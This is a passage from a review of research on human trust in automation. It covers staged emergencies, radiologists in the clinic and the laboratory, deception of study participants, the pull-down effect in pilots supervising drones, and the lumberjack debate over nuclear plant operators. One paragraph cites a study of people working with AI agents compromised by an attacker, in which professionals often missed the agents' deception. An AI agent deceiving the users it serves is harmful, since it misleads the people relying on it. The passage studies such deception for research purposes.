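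A staged emergency is more convincing because participants may believe the danger is real. In a 2016 experiment, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

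This is striking evidence of overreliance, but it reveals little about the effect of stakes. Everyone faced the alarm, so we can't tell whether people would have followed the robot just as readily without one. Some may also have suspected that the fire was part of the study, or assumed that researchers would not let their robot lead anyone into danger. And even if the fire convinced them, they lacked the training that a firefighter or a pilot would bring to an emergency.

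### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

The closest test on experts did not involve AI. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms (breast X-rays) in a laboratory. Each radiologist had already read some of them in the clinic, and the rest came from a common set that none of the nine had read there. In the clinic, a radiologist's decision determined whether a woman came back for more tests, whereas in the laboratory it affected nobody.

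On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035), and they differed less from one another there (P < .01). Both results fit the idea that experts take more care when a patient depends on them, but the two settings also differed in other ways. Memory is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists saw the images in the clinic first, so remembering them should have helped in the laboratory.

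A more serious rival explanation is that the laboratory sets contained a larger share of abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of rarity directly in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. According to a news report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

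Rarity has a similar effect when nothing is at stake. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment in which members of the public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did.

One study found that radiologists did better in the clinic, while the other found that they missed more cancers there. Both can be right, because Gur and colleagues counted missed cancers and false alarms, whereas the figures of 30% and 12% cover only missed cancers. A radiologist who expects few cancers will call fewer women back, and so will miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. Since the rarity of cancer would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other, it doesn't easily explain better performance overall. The choice of cases might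 explain it, because if a radiologist missed a cancer in the clinic and nobody found it later, the records would count that woman as healthy and make the clinic look better than it was. Familiar equipment and routines could also have helped. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the clinic's advantage came from the stakes.

It is also uncertain whether radiologists who do best in a laboratory do best at work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study of 27 American radiologists who read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Those who were good at clearing healthy women in the clinic tended to be good at it in the test (a correlation of 0.41), but there was no evidence of such a link for finding cancers (−0.18, with a margin of uncertainty from −0.27 to 0.59). Miglioretti and colleagues also cite another study that found moderate correlations, between 0.30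 and 0.57, for several measures.

The effect of rarity matters because mistakes are usually common in experiments on AI advice. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in Johnson's experiment and in half of them in Haduong and Smith's. An expert at work may use a system that makes one mistake in several hundred cases. If rarity makes AI errors easier to miss, as it does with cancers, the expert will miss a larger share of them than participants do in experiments, even though a patient's health depends on catching them.

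### How deception can spoil later studies

Researchers sometimes lie about the stakes to make them feel real. After Johnson's experiment, participants learnt that the bonus rules had been a deception, and everyone received the full £4.50. This gave them reason to doubt the next researcher who told them that their pay depended on their answers. Johnson recruited through the website Prolific, as did Freel and colleagues and Haduong and Smith. Someone who had taken part in Johnson's study might ignore a genuine penalty of 80 cents in a later study, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that stakes don't matter.

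Experimental economists avoid deception partly for this reason. Collins (2026) explains in *The AI behind the curtain* that these economists can hardly publish a study that deceives its participants, whereas deception is common in psychology and in research on how people use computers. Suspicion can also change behaviour within a single study. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group.

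Lying to participants about the AI causes similar problems. Collins describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first suggestion. The researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that supported this, but in the test the advice they saw was right only 58.3% of the time. Participants who followed it too often may have been anchored, or they may have believed what the researchers told them. Other experiments use no AI, only answers that the researchers wrote beforehand, and participants who notice this will no longer behave as they would with a real system.

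Collins admits to not knowing how much deception in one study affects the next. Deception is still worth avoiding where researchers can easily do without it. They can pay the bonuses they announce, and language models have made it much easier to use a working AI instead of faking one. Virtual reality studies can simulate a fall without lying about the danger, because participants know it isn't real. A staged fire requires deceiving participants, who may then mistake the next alarm for an experiment.

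### More effort, but not always better decisions

Higher stakes did not consistently raise or lower trust across these experiments. Stated trust stayed the same in Johnson's experiment and at 70 metres in virtual reality, but fell in a 2024 experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues that compared advice from people and from AI. According to Fike and colleagues' summary of that experiment, high risk lowered stated trust in the AI more than it lowered actual reliance. People relied on the aid less when they could fall, checking it more, but relied on it more when a larger bonus and a sicker animal were at stake, accepting more wrong diagnoses.

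One explanation is that high stakes make people try harder, but that this helps only if they can check the machine. The participants in virtual reality could look at their instruments. People who judged hotel reviews were barely better than chance, and Johnson's participants had only just learnt about the disease, so thinking harder may not have helped them much. Anxiety about making a mistake may then have made the machine's answer more attractive. Researchers could test this by varying both the stakes and the means of checking in the same experiment. If the explanation is right, experts should benefit more from high stakes than students do, because they know more ways to check.

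Stakes may also change how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly. In this group, the reliability of an automated aid affected compliance through participants' trust in it, while trust played no detectable part among those who heard no such threat. People with nothing to lose may follow a system they distrust because checking it is too much trouble. If so, trust questionnaires should predict the behaviour of pilots better than that of students in an experiment without stakes, though the only threat in this study was extra unpaid time.

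## Do trust effects found in students also appear in fighter pilots?

People at work often supervise several automated aids at once, and one may go wrong while the others work perfectly. In experiments with students, errors by one aid have repeatedly lowered trust in the reliable ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. A fighter pilot directing four drones would waste three good ones if errors by the fourth made the pilot distrust them all. In 2024, researchers led by the US Air Force looked for the effect in experienced fighter pilots and did not find it. The pilots' expertise may be the reason, but their task also differed from the students' in several ways.

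### How one bad aid lowers trust in good ones

Suppose the air traffic controllers' console has a second aid, which warns when an aircraft is too low. In one group of students, both aids work perfectly, and the students give each an average trust rating of 90 out of 100. In another group, the conflict alert is right only 70% of the time. If this group gives the conflict alert an average of 50 but still gives the altitude warning 90, the students have component-specific trust, which means they judge each aid by its own record. If they give both aids 50, their trust is system-wide.

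The altitude warning might also drop to 75. These students can tell the two aids apart, but the bad aid has still lowered the good one's rating by 15 points. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare ratings of the good aid with and without a bad aid present, not just ratings of the two aids.

Early experiments suggested that trust can be specific to one component of a system. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

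Keller and Rice came to the opposite conclusion in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice participants could accept or ignore. Depending on the condition, an aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. People trusted a perfect aid less when the other one was unreliable. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016), Rice, Winter and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this experiment. The sample was small and came from a single university, and with only two gauges, the bad aid made up half of the system.

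Later experiments made the unreliable aid a smaller part of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges and gave participants information and feedback about the aids. This improved their performance, but their pattern of agreement with the aids still suggested largely system-wide trust. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time, and its errors were either all false alarms or all missed failures. The other seven aids were perfect, but both kinds of error made participants trust them less. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, a conference paper on the same design, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) reported that false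 alarms reduced trust in the perfect aids more than misses did, and that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance.

Rice and Winter's team also measured the loss of trust in two surveys. In the first, 94 people online imagined a flight, and in one version the oxygen masks fell by mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. The failure explained 37% of the variation in ratings that other effects left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.37). In the second survey, which asked 120 people about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, the figure was 33%. Both figures average over all five devices, including the one that failed, so they overstate how far distrust spread to the rest. Participants also had no evidence about the other devices, so the mask failure gave them some reason to wonder how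 well the airline maintained its autopilot.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, ran the student experiment most like the later pilot study. Participants supervised four simulated drones, whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. They could accept a label or check the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gives more detail about the 161 students who took part. For some, one drone was right only 70% of the time, while for the rest all four were always right. Some students knew each drone's accuracy from the start and received feedback after every response, and the others had neither.

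Among the students without this information, those with a bad drone trusted all four about equally. This need not be a bias, because someone who knows that mistakes are happening, but not which drone is making them, should trust every drone a little less. The informed students are better evidence for the pull-down effect. They matched their trust more closely to each drone's accuracy, but the bad drone still lowered their trust in the three good ones, which they knew were always right.

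Making drones look different does not seem to prevent the problem of system-wide trust. Lopez and Pak's team cite a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which half the participants had four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust was system-wide whether or not the drones looked alike. Lopez and Pak's team suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as another drone.

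### Thirteen pilots in a simulated cockpit

*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (Lyons, Mator and colleagues, 2024) presents the study of fighter pilots. Dolan reports its results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024), with comments from Joseph Lyons, a scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Mator and Piper describe the method in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides written during data collection.

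The slides give a sample of 16 pilots, but the published study had 13. The active and retired pilots had many hours in fighters such as the F-16 and F-35. Each flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. In two missions, all four drones flew properly. In each of the other four, one drone lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager (an officer who directs aircraft from elsewhere) pointed it out over the headset. At the end of every mission, the pilot picked one drone to strike a high-value ground target.

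After each mission, pilots used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding it had been to work with them. The trust scale measured intentions to rely on a drone. Each pilot encountered 24 drones: four that made an error, 12 that flew properly alongside a drone that made an error, and eight in missions without errors. A pull-down effect would mean that pilots trusted the 12 less than the eight.

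An unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, and the pilots distinguished between the reliable and unreliable drones. With 13 pilots, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Lyons told Dolan, "These findings need to be replicated across other samples and other domains of interest."

Pilots found the erring drones significantly more demanding to work with. They also reported less workload with drones they trusted more, which Dolan takes as a hint that trust can reduce workload. But the lag itself may explain both ratings, since it gave pilots a reason to trust a drone less and something extra to watch and report.

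In some missions, the researchers also tried to make the drones seem different from one another by giving two the type name SNAKE and two the type name LION, with hints that the types had different capabilities. In the other missions, all four had the same type name. This made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons was surprised, and suggested that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using. A simpler explanation is that the pilots may already have been judging each drone separately, which would leave no pull-down effect for the type names to reduce. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a mixed formation would help people who do show the effect.

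The choice of a drone for the strike is a behavioural measure, but it cannot reveal a pull-down effect. A pilot who avoids the drone that lagged shows he can tell it from the others. He might still trust all four less than before, but would have to pick one anyway. The evidence against the effect therefore comes from the ratings alone.

Those ratings also have a weakness, because every pilot flew both kinds of mission. If a lagging drone in the second mission made a pilot warier of all drones from then on, he would also give lower ratings in a faultless fourth mission. That would shrink the gap between the two kinds of mission and hide the effect. Walliser's team avoided this problem by giving each student either one bad drone or none.

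On the R3 rubric, the study scores 3 for operators, 1 for tools and 0 for consequences. It scores 1 for tools because the researchers simulated the drones. The study is more realistic than the student experiments only in its operators and cockpit.

### Whether expertise explains the difference

Dolan presents the result as a sign that experience lets pilots judge each drone on its merits. That may be right, but the simulator study had only pilots, so they can only be compared with novices in earlier experiments, which also differed in many other ways.

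| | Students with gauges | Students with drones | Pilots with drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Accept or ignore advice about system failures | Accept or check the labels on photographs | Watch a formation, report errors and choose a drone for a strike |
| Error | False alarm or missed failure | Wrong label | Lagging in formation, then recovering |
| Frequency | 15% to 30% of the bad aid's decisions | 30% of the bad drone's decisions | One error in each of four missions |
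| Feedback | In some conditions | For some participants | The air battle manager named any error the pilot had not reported |

The type of error may matter most. When an aid gives bad advice, people doubt how it reaches its conclusions and may suspect that the aids next to it work the same way. A drone that falls behind and catches up again has only flown badly for a moment, and even students might not trust the other three drones less because of it. The pilots also saw only four errors in the whole session, whereas people using an aid that is wrong 30% of the time keep seeing signs that something is wrong.

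Feedback is another plausible explanation for some of the difference between students and pilots. The air battle manager told pilots which drone had erred. In Walliser's experiment, students who received information about accuracy also became better at telling the drones apart, though this information did not remove the effect entirely.

Students can also show component-specific trust under the right conditions, so it doesn't require flying experience. Lopez, Watkins and Pak had 82 students use a simulated smart home in which voice assistants adjusted the lights in four rooms. The assistants always got the lights right at first, but then the system for one room became only 60% reliable. When a single assistant spoke for all four rooms, students' trust in every room's system changed. When each room had its own assistant, with its own name and voice, students lost trust only in the faulty one.

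Their behaviour distinguished between the aids more than their ratings did. Even the students with a single assistant cut back only on the faulty room's automation. People may therefore keep using a reliable aid even after their trust rating of it drops, so a study that relies on ratings may exaggerate the practical harm of the pull-down effect. This is less of a concern for the gauge experiments, which also measured whether people followed the aids.

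A direct test of expertise would give students and pilots the same task. Pilots could do the eight-gauge task on a laptop in little time. If they showed a pull-down effect there, their experience alone could not explain why they didn't show one in the cockpit. If they showed none while students did, the case for expertise would be much stronger. In 2016, Rice and Winter's team asked whether pilots would react as their online participants did, and recommended teaching pilots about the effect and about which aircraft systems depend on one another. Expertise probably brings knowledge of these dependencies. When one system fails, a pilot with that knowledge has good reason to distrust another that shares its sensor, but not one that shares nothing with it.

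Other recent evidence suggests that experts are not always better at spotting a machine's faults. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people working with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that an attacker had compromised. In certain scenarios, domain professionals noticed the deception less often than general users. Expertise may well help fighter pilots notice a drone out of position, which they have learnt to see, without helping professionals notice a fault that an attacker is trying to hide.

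### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

Researchers distinguish three kinds of simulator fidelity, and calling the pilots' cockpit "high-fidelity" doesn't specify which kind is meant. Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real aircraft. Functional fidelity is how closely it behaves like the aircraft, for instance whether it stalls at the right speed. Psychological fidelity is how closely it reproduces the mental demands of the job, such as dividing attention, remembering procedures and deciding under pressure.

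A simulator can have one kind of realism without the others. Pilots sometimes rehearse a flight in an ordinary chair, reaching for imaginary switches in the correct order. This makes them recall the procedure, even though the chair is nothing like a cockpit and nothing responds to their movements. A full-motion simulator puts the pilot in a very realistic seat, but the workload is very unrealistic if the pilot only has to watch a drone fly straight.

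For research on trust, functional fidelity matters most in the machine that people are supposed to trust. If real drones tend to fail together because they run the same software, a study in which only one drone ever fails will make component-specific trust look wiser than it is. Lyons, Mator and colleagues had to choose an error for their drones and chose a lag that corrected itself. Future drones may never have this fault, and a very realistic cockpit can't make up for that.

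Psychological fidelity also matters, because keeping track of several aids separately takes effort, and people may be more likely to judge them as a group when they are busy. The pilots had to monitor four drones and their surroundings while preparing a strike, which probably reproduced some of the demands of a mission. But they were not under real fire, and that danger is hard to simulate even in a very good cockpit.

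### Working software in a simulated mission

Donnot and colleagues increased functional fidelity by using software that worked. They had four experienced Mirage 2000 pilots fly a bombing mission in a simulator with PathOptim, a program that calculates routes through enemy air defences. Pilots had to cross hostile territory below 10,000 feet, bomb the target on time and return without enemy radar detecting them. PathOptim offered three kinds of route. Green routes stayed out of surface-to-air missile range as far as possible, red routes were the fastest, and amber routes were a compromise.

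New missile sites appeared during the flight and others vanished, so pilots had to refresh PathOptim to get an updated route. At one point they met soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat that PathOptim could not take into account. Because the pilots knew about this limitation, the researchers could check whether the pilots would turn to the software when it could not help.

The researchers replayed each mission, using eye tracking, radio communications and cockpit actions to work out what the pilot had done, and classified each event:

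- trust: the pilot used PathOptim when it could help
- undertrust: the pilot refreshed PathOptim but ignored its routes ("defiance"), or neither refreshed it nor followed a route ("distrust")
- overtrust: the pilot failed to refresh PathOptim when a change made it necessary, or refreshed it when it could not help

All four pilots hit the target and survived. They followed PathOptim's routes for between 62% and 73% of their flying time. The share of events that counted as trust varied much more, from 33% to 82%, and tended to be higher for pilots with more events.

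Donnot and colleagues conclude from this last pattern that trust grows with use, but their counting method alone could produce the pattern. They counted the planned events and every additional time a pilot used PathOptim. Suppose a pilot responds well to three of six planned events, so his measured trust is 50%. If he then uses PathOptim six more times when it can help, his total is nine good responses out of 12, or 75%, though he handled the planned events no better.

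The categories also describe reliance more than trust. A pilot too busy watching an enemy fighter to use PathOptim would count as distrusting it, because Donnot and colleagues deliberately gave behaviour priority over feelings.

The study is more useful as a source of design advice. The researchers examined why each case of undertrust or overtrust occurred and learned what pilots needed from the software. For example, pilots needed to know how far they could stray from a route before it stopped being safe, and they wanted routes that ran through valleys instead of over hilltops. A faked system with scripted advice would be unlikely to have exposed such problems. The experiment scores 3 for operators and 0 for consequences, and 2 for tools if PathOptim counts as a system meant for real use.

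### Live flight with simulated autonomy

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied participants in flight during live combat manoeuvres. An autonomous agent appeared to be flying the aircraft, although its control was simulated. Participants had to divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing other combat tasks, sometimes with the help of a new system for calibrating attention. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, head movements, task performance, workload and trust.

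With the attention system, participants did better at their tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The added trust is a benefit only if the autonomy flew well enough to justify it, because pilots who trust it too much might be slower to take over when something goes wrong.

The experiment compared conditions using a real aircraft and real manoeuvres. It still scores 1 for tools, the same as the simulated drones, because the tool that pilots were supposed to trust was the autonomy, not the aircraft.

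*Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier live-flight study in which six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School judged an agent in dogfights. A human pilot stood in for the machine by carrying out the agent's directions. The students rated the appropriateness of the agent's behaviour differently depending on how difficult the opponent was. This suggests that pilots' opinions of an agent depend partly on the situations they see it in, so a study that shows them only easy fights may misjudge how they would view it in hard ones.

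Having a human pilot carry out the agent's directions makes such experiments possible before anyone is willing to let the agent fly, and it also changes what the pilots have at stake. High-speed manoeuvres are still dangerous, but the human at the controls can refuse a direction that would cause a crash. Someone who knows this risks less by trusting the agent too much.

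## Did a laboratory finding about automation hold for nuclear plant operators?

Researchers in nuclear power have argued at length over another laboratory finding that did not appear in experts. Experiments, mostly with students, suggest that the more a machine does for people, the worse they cope when it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this pattern in licensed reactor operators and did not find it. They concluded that the laboratory evidence was a poor guide for people who design control rooms. The researchers who had assembled that evidence replied that the study of operators did not properly test the finding.

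The dispute is about how well operators perform and keep track of the plant, not how much they say they trust a machine. It still matters for research on trust because overtrust is a common explanation for the laboratory finding. People who have watched a machine work well for an hour may stop checking it and miss its first mistake. If trained crews keep checking, warnings about overtrust based on student data may not apply to them.

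### Why more automation might mean a harder fall

The degree of automation is the share of a task that a machine takes over. Researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The air traffic controllers' aid could highlight aircraft that are close together, predict which of them will pass too close, recommend a turn, or itself send the instruction to the aircraft. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes over a later stage or gets more authority within a stage, for example when it turns the aircraft unless the controller objects, instead of waiting for her approval. These degrees are only ranks, so researchers can say that an aid that sends the instruction ranks above one that recommends it, but not by how much.

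Christopher Wickens and his colleagues predict that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people will perform better and have less to do while the machine works, but perform worse when it fails. They should do worse because they lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of navigation aids for surgeons. A more automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it is right, but its errors should do more damage than those of a simpler aid.

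The main evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It covers 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average of 0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). Harm seemed most likely once a machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, which for the controllers would be the step from warning of a conflict to recommending a turn.

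### Who took part in the 18 experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. They saw little sign of the predicted effects in those four. Most of the correlations were zero, and in one experiment, where military personnel planned drone routes, routine performance got worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that leaving out these four studies would probably make the model better at predicting how students do on tasks they can learn in a few hours.

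But a correlation of zero is weak evidence here. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small experiment could score zero even if its averages differed in the predicted direction. The drone experiment had six participants, and another with military personnel had three in each condition. In a third, twenty air traffic controllers tended to do better without a conflict aid than with an unreliable one, but the difference was not significant (p = .14), so it also counted as zero. In the remaining experiment, airline pilots used a full simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning's table shows only that more automation helped these pilots in routine flight, but the 2014 meta-analysis also cites the experiment as an example of worse performance when automation fails. The experiments with experts provided too little evidence to support or refute the prediction.

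### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction using data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant systems that operators run from a control room. In an earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they explained that the data came from a 2002 experiment, which they had reanalysed. Other researchers had run the experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

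Eight crews of three operators used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the steps of a plant procedure and can send some commands itself. Each crew worked once without the system's automation and once at each of three degrees of automation, so each crew served as its own comparison (a within-subject design).

Jamieson and Skraaning later described the sessions. A crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could fix by closing a separate block valve. Then there was a disturbance in the plant, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and the relief system activated again. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the temperature would drop fast and the reactor would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor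 shut down automatically, which set off the relief system once more. The faulty valve and the disturbance differed from session to session.

More automation did not significantly change how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the failure or how heavy they found the workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The overall difference between the four conditions was borderline (p = .05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result (p = .01). The trend accounted for 30% of the variation that other effects left unexplained.

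The awareness figures seem to come from individual operators, not crews. When every participant goes through four conditions, a standard analysis has error degrees of freedom equal to the number of participants minus one, multiplied by three. Jamieson and Skraaning report 63, which fits 22 participants (21 × 3) but not eight crews. Three people who share a control room see the same events and talk about them, so their answers are not independent. Treating those answers as independent can make a trend look more certain than data from eight crews justify.

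On the R3 rubric, the study scores 3 for operators, 2 for tools if the procedure system counts as one meant for real use, and 0 for consequences. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from it that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues raised five objections.

### Which machine failed?

The lumberjack prediction is about failures of the automation itself. In the simulator, a valve failed while the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test would have made the procedure system disappear without warning, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical state of the relief system. A more automated aid that keeps working might even help a crew deal with a broken valve, so finding no harm would not be surprising.

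Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve disabled the aid as well. The next step of the procedure required all the relief valves to be closed, so the automation stopped and the crew had to take over. The crew did lose the aid when it needed help, but an aid that stops gives operators a reason to look for a problem. They would have less reason to look if the aid kept running and recommended a wrong step with no sign of uncertainty. The study therefore leaves out the failure for which overtrust should matter most. Researchers could have programmed the procedure system to make a mistake in the same simulator with the same crews, so realism did not force this omission. It happened because the study reused an experiment that was not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

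Reuse also explains why the study did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning state in their article. Wickens and colleagues object that the prediction is about a trade-off, so a study can't test it without measuring both sides. If the procedure system did not help crews during routine operation, they may never have come to depend on it, and losing it would then have little effect on their performance.

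The classification of the results changed between 2018 and 2020. In the tables that Jamieson and Skraaning published and presented in 2018, this experiment has a zero under routine performance and a blank under performance after a failure. In the 2020 article, task performance counts as performance after a failure. How a crew performs when handling a stuck valve with a working aid could plausibly go in either column, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about which one is right.

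A sister experiment from the same year did measure both sides of the trade-off, in a French simulator. Its statistics are consistent with six participants. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < .014) but had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This supports the lumberjack prediction that automation helps routine work, but not that it causes problems when it fails. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. With such a small sample, an adverse effect would also have had to be very large to be detected.

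### What the operators knew and how they felt

The finding that awareness increased depends on an unusual questionnaire. At the end of a session, operators rated how important each of eight plant measurements had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers scored whether each rating agreed with a judgement experts had made beforehand. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant.

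In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning call this criticism disingenuous because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as inferring a loss of awareness from people's mistakes. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire works. They gave a better defence in their 2018 talk, where they said that scores changed when researchers changed the scenario and that the questionnaire had performed well in another Halden experiment.

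Operators' general knowledge of the plant can't easily explain the upward trend, since the same operators worked under all four conditions. A more troublesome possibility is that the automated procedures drew their attention to the measurements that mattered, so they could have given better answers afterwards without following the plant more closely at the time.

This problem comes partly from realism. The usual way to measure awareness is to freeze the simulation, blank the displays and ask people what was on them. Halden researchers worried that these freezes would disturb the crews' work. They had earlier tried tracking operators' eye movements, and the results correlated at about 0.5 with those of a freeze-and-ask method, but scoring the recordings by hand took too long. They meant the questionnaire to capture some of the same information with less work. But the correlation is evidence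 for the eye tracking, and little evidence for the questionnaire that replaced it.

The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack prediction better. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble from being "out of the loop", or too little involved to follow what is happening. The degree of automation accounted for 41% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings, and question why anyone collected them if they can't help designers.

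Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about how operators feel. The operators may have been unfamiliar with the automation or disliked it, or the researchers' expectations may have influenced them. In *The Harder They Fall?* they also complain that the literature never makes clear whether being out of the loop causes lost awareness, results from it or is the same thing.

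Both sides accept the ratings but disagree about what they mean, so the dispute isn't about realism or reused data. The two kinds of result may be compatible, because operators who feel out of the loop may trust the automation less, check the plant more often and so perform as well as before. The ratings would then be an early sign of a problem that the crews were working hard to contain. The experiment can't confirm this without a measure of how often operators checked the plant.

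### Eight crews and a recurring fault

Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues say that researchers who argue from a statistically nonsignificant result must show that their study could have detected an effect if there was one. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, though power depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect. They also suspect that any lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are too small to matter.

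The additional data address much of the objection about sample size, but they come from the same kind of simulator session, so they can't correct a flaw in the test itself. If the valve was the wrong thing to break, more sessions with broken equipment would not help.

The small sample and the variation between scenarios are both drawbacks of realism. To give a crew a new problem each time, researchers must change the disturbance. Some disturbances are harder than others, which adds noise to the comparison between degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning list this problem among the criticisms they received, and answer that other experiments at Halden found the expected effects with similar methods.

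A later critic added that every session contained a stuck valve, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first, whereas failures in service are rare. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer, since some discovered the block valve late or tried less useful approaches, and others never solved the problem. The task therefore stayed difficult, but the crews may still have been better prepared for a failure in the fourth session than in the first, and people who expect trouble may watch even a highly automated system closely.

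### When automation can't be separated from the work

An older Halden experiment shows a conflict between realism and control that is harder to resolve. Its designers assumed in 1998 that automation and work are so entangled in a real plant that separating them would produce artificial results. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer therefore wrote six realistic scenarios and classified each as having a high or low level of automation, rather than varying the automation within the same task. Jamieson and Skraaning describe this as a deliberate choice of ecological validity over internal validity. If crews did worse in a highly automated scenario, the cause could have been the automation or a harder scenario.

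Jamieson and Skraaning tried to make the data usable by calculating the level of automation in each scenario. They had records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and of when operators had done a device's work by hand. They counted devices, added up durations, subtracted manual work and tried several combinations. None of the formulas reproduced the experts' classification, and they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by choosing a suitable formula.

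They take this as a reason to doubt that "level of automation" describes anything real in a complex plant. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a similar experience at several airlines. The airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. But the 2002 experiment shows that researchers can vary automation on its own, at least within one tool. The procedure system had four settings that everyone could put in order, and the crews, simulator and plant stayed the same. The problem in 1998 came from assigning a single level of automation to a whole plant.

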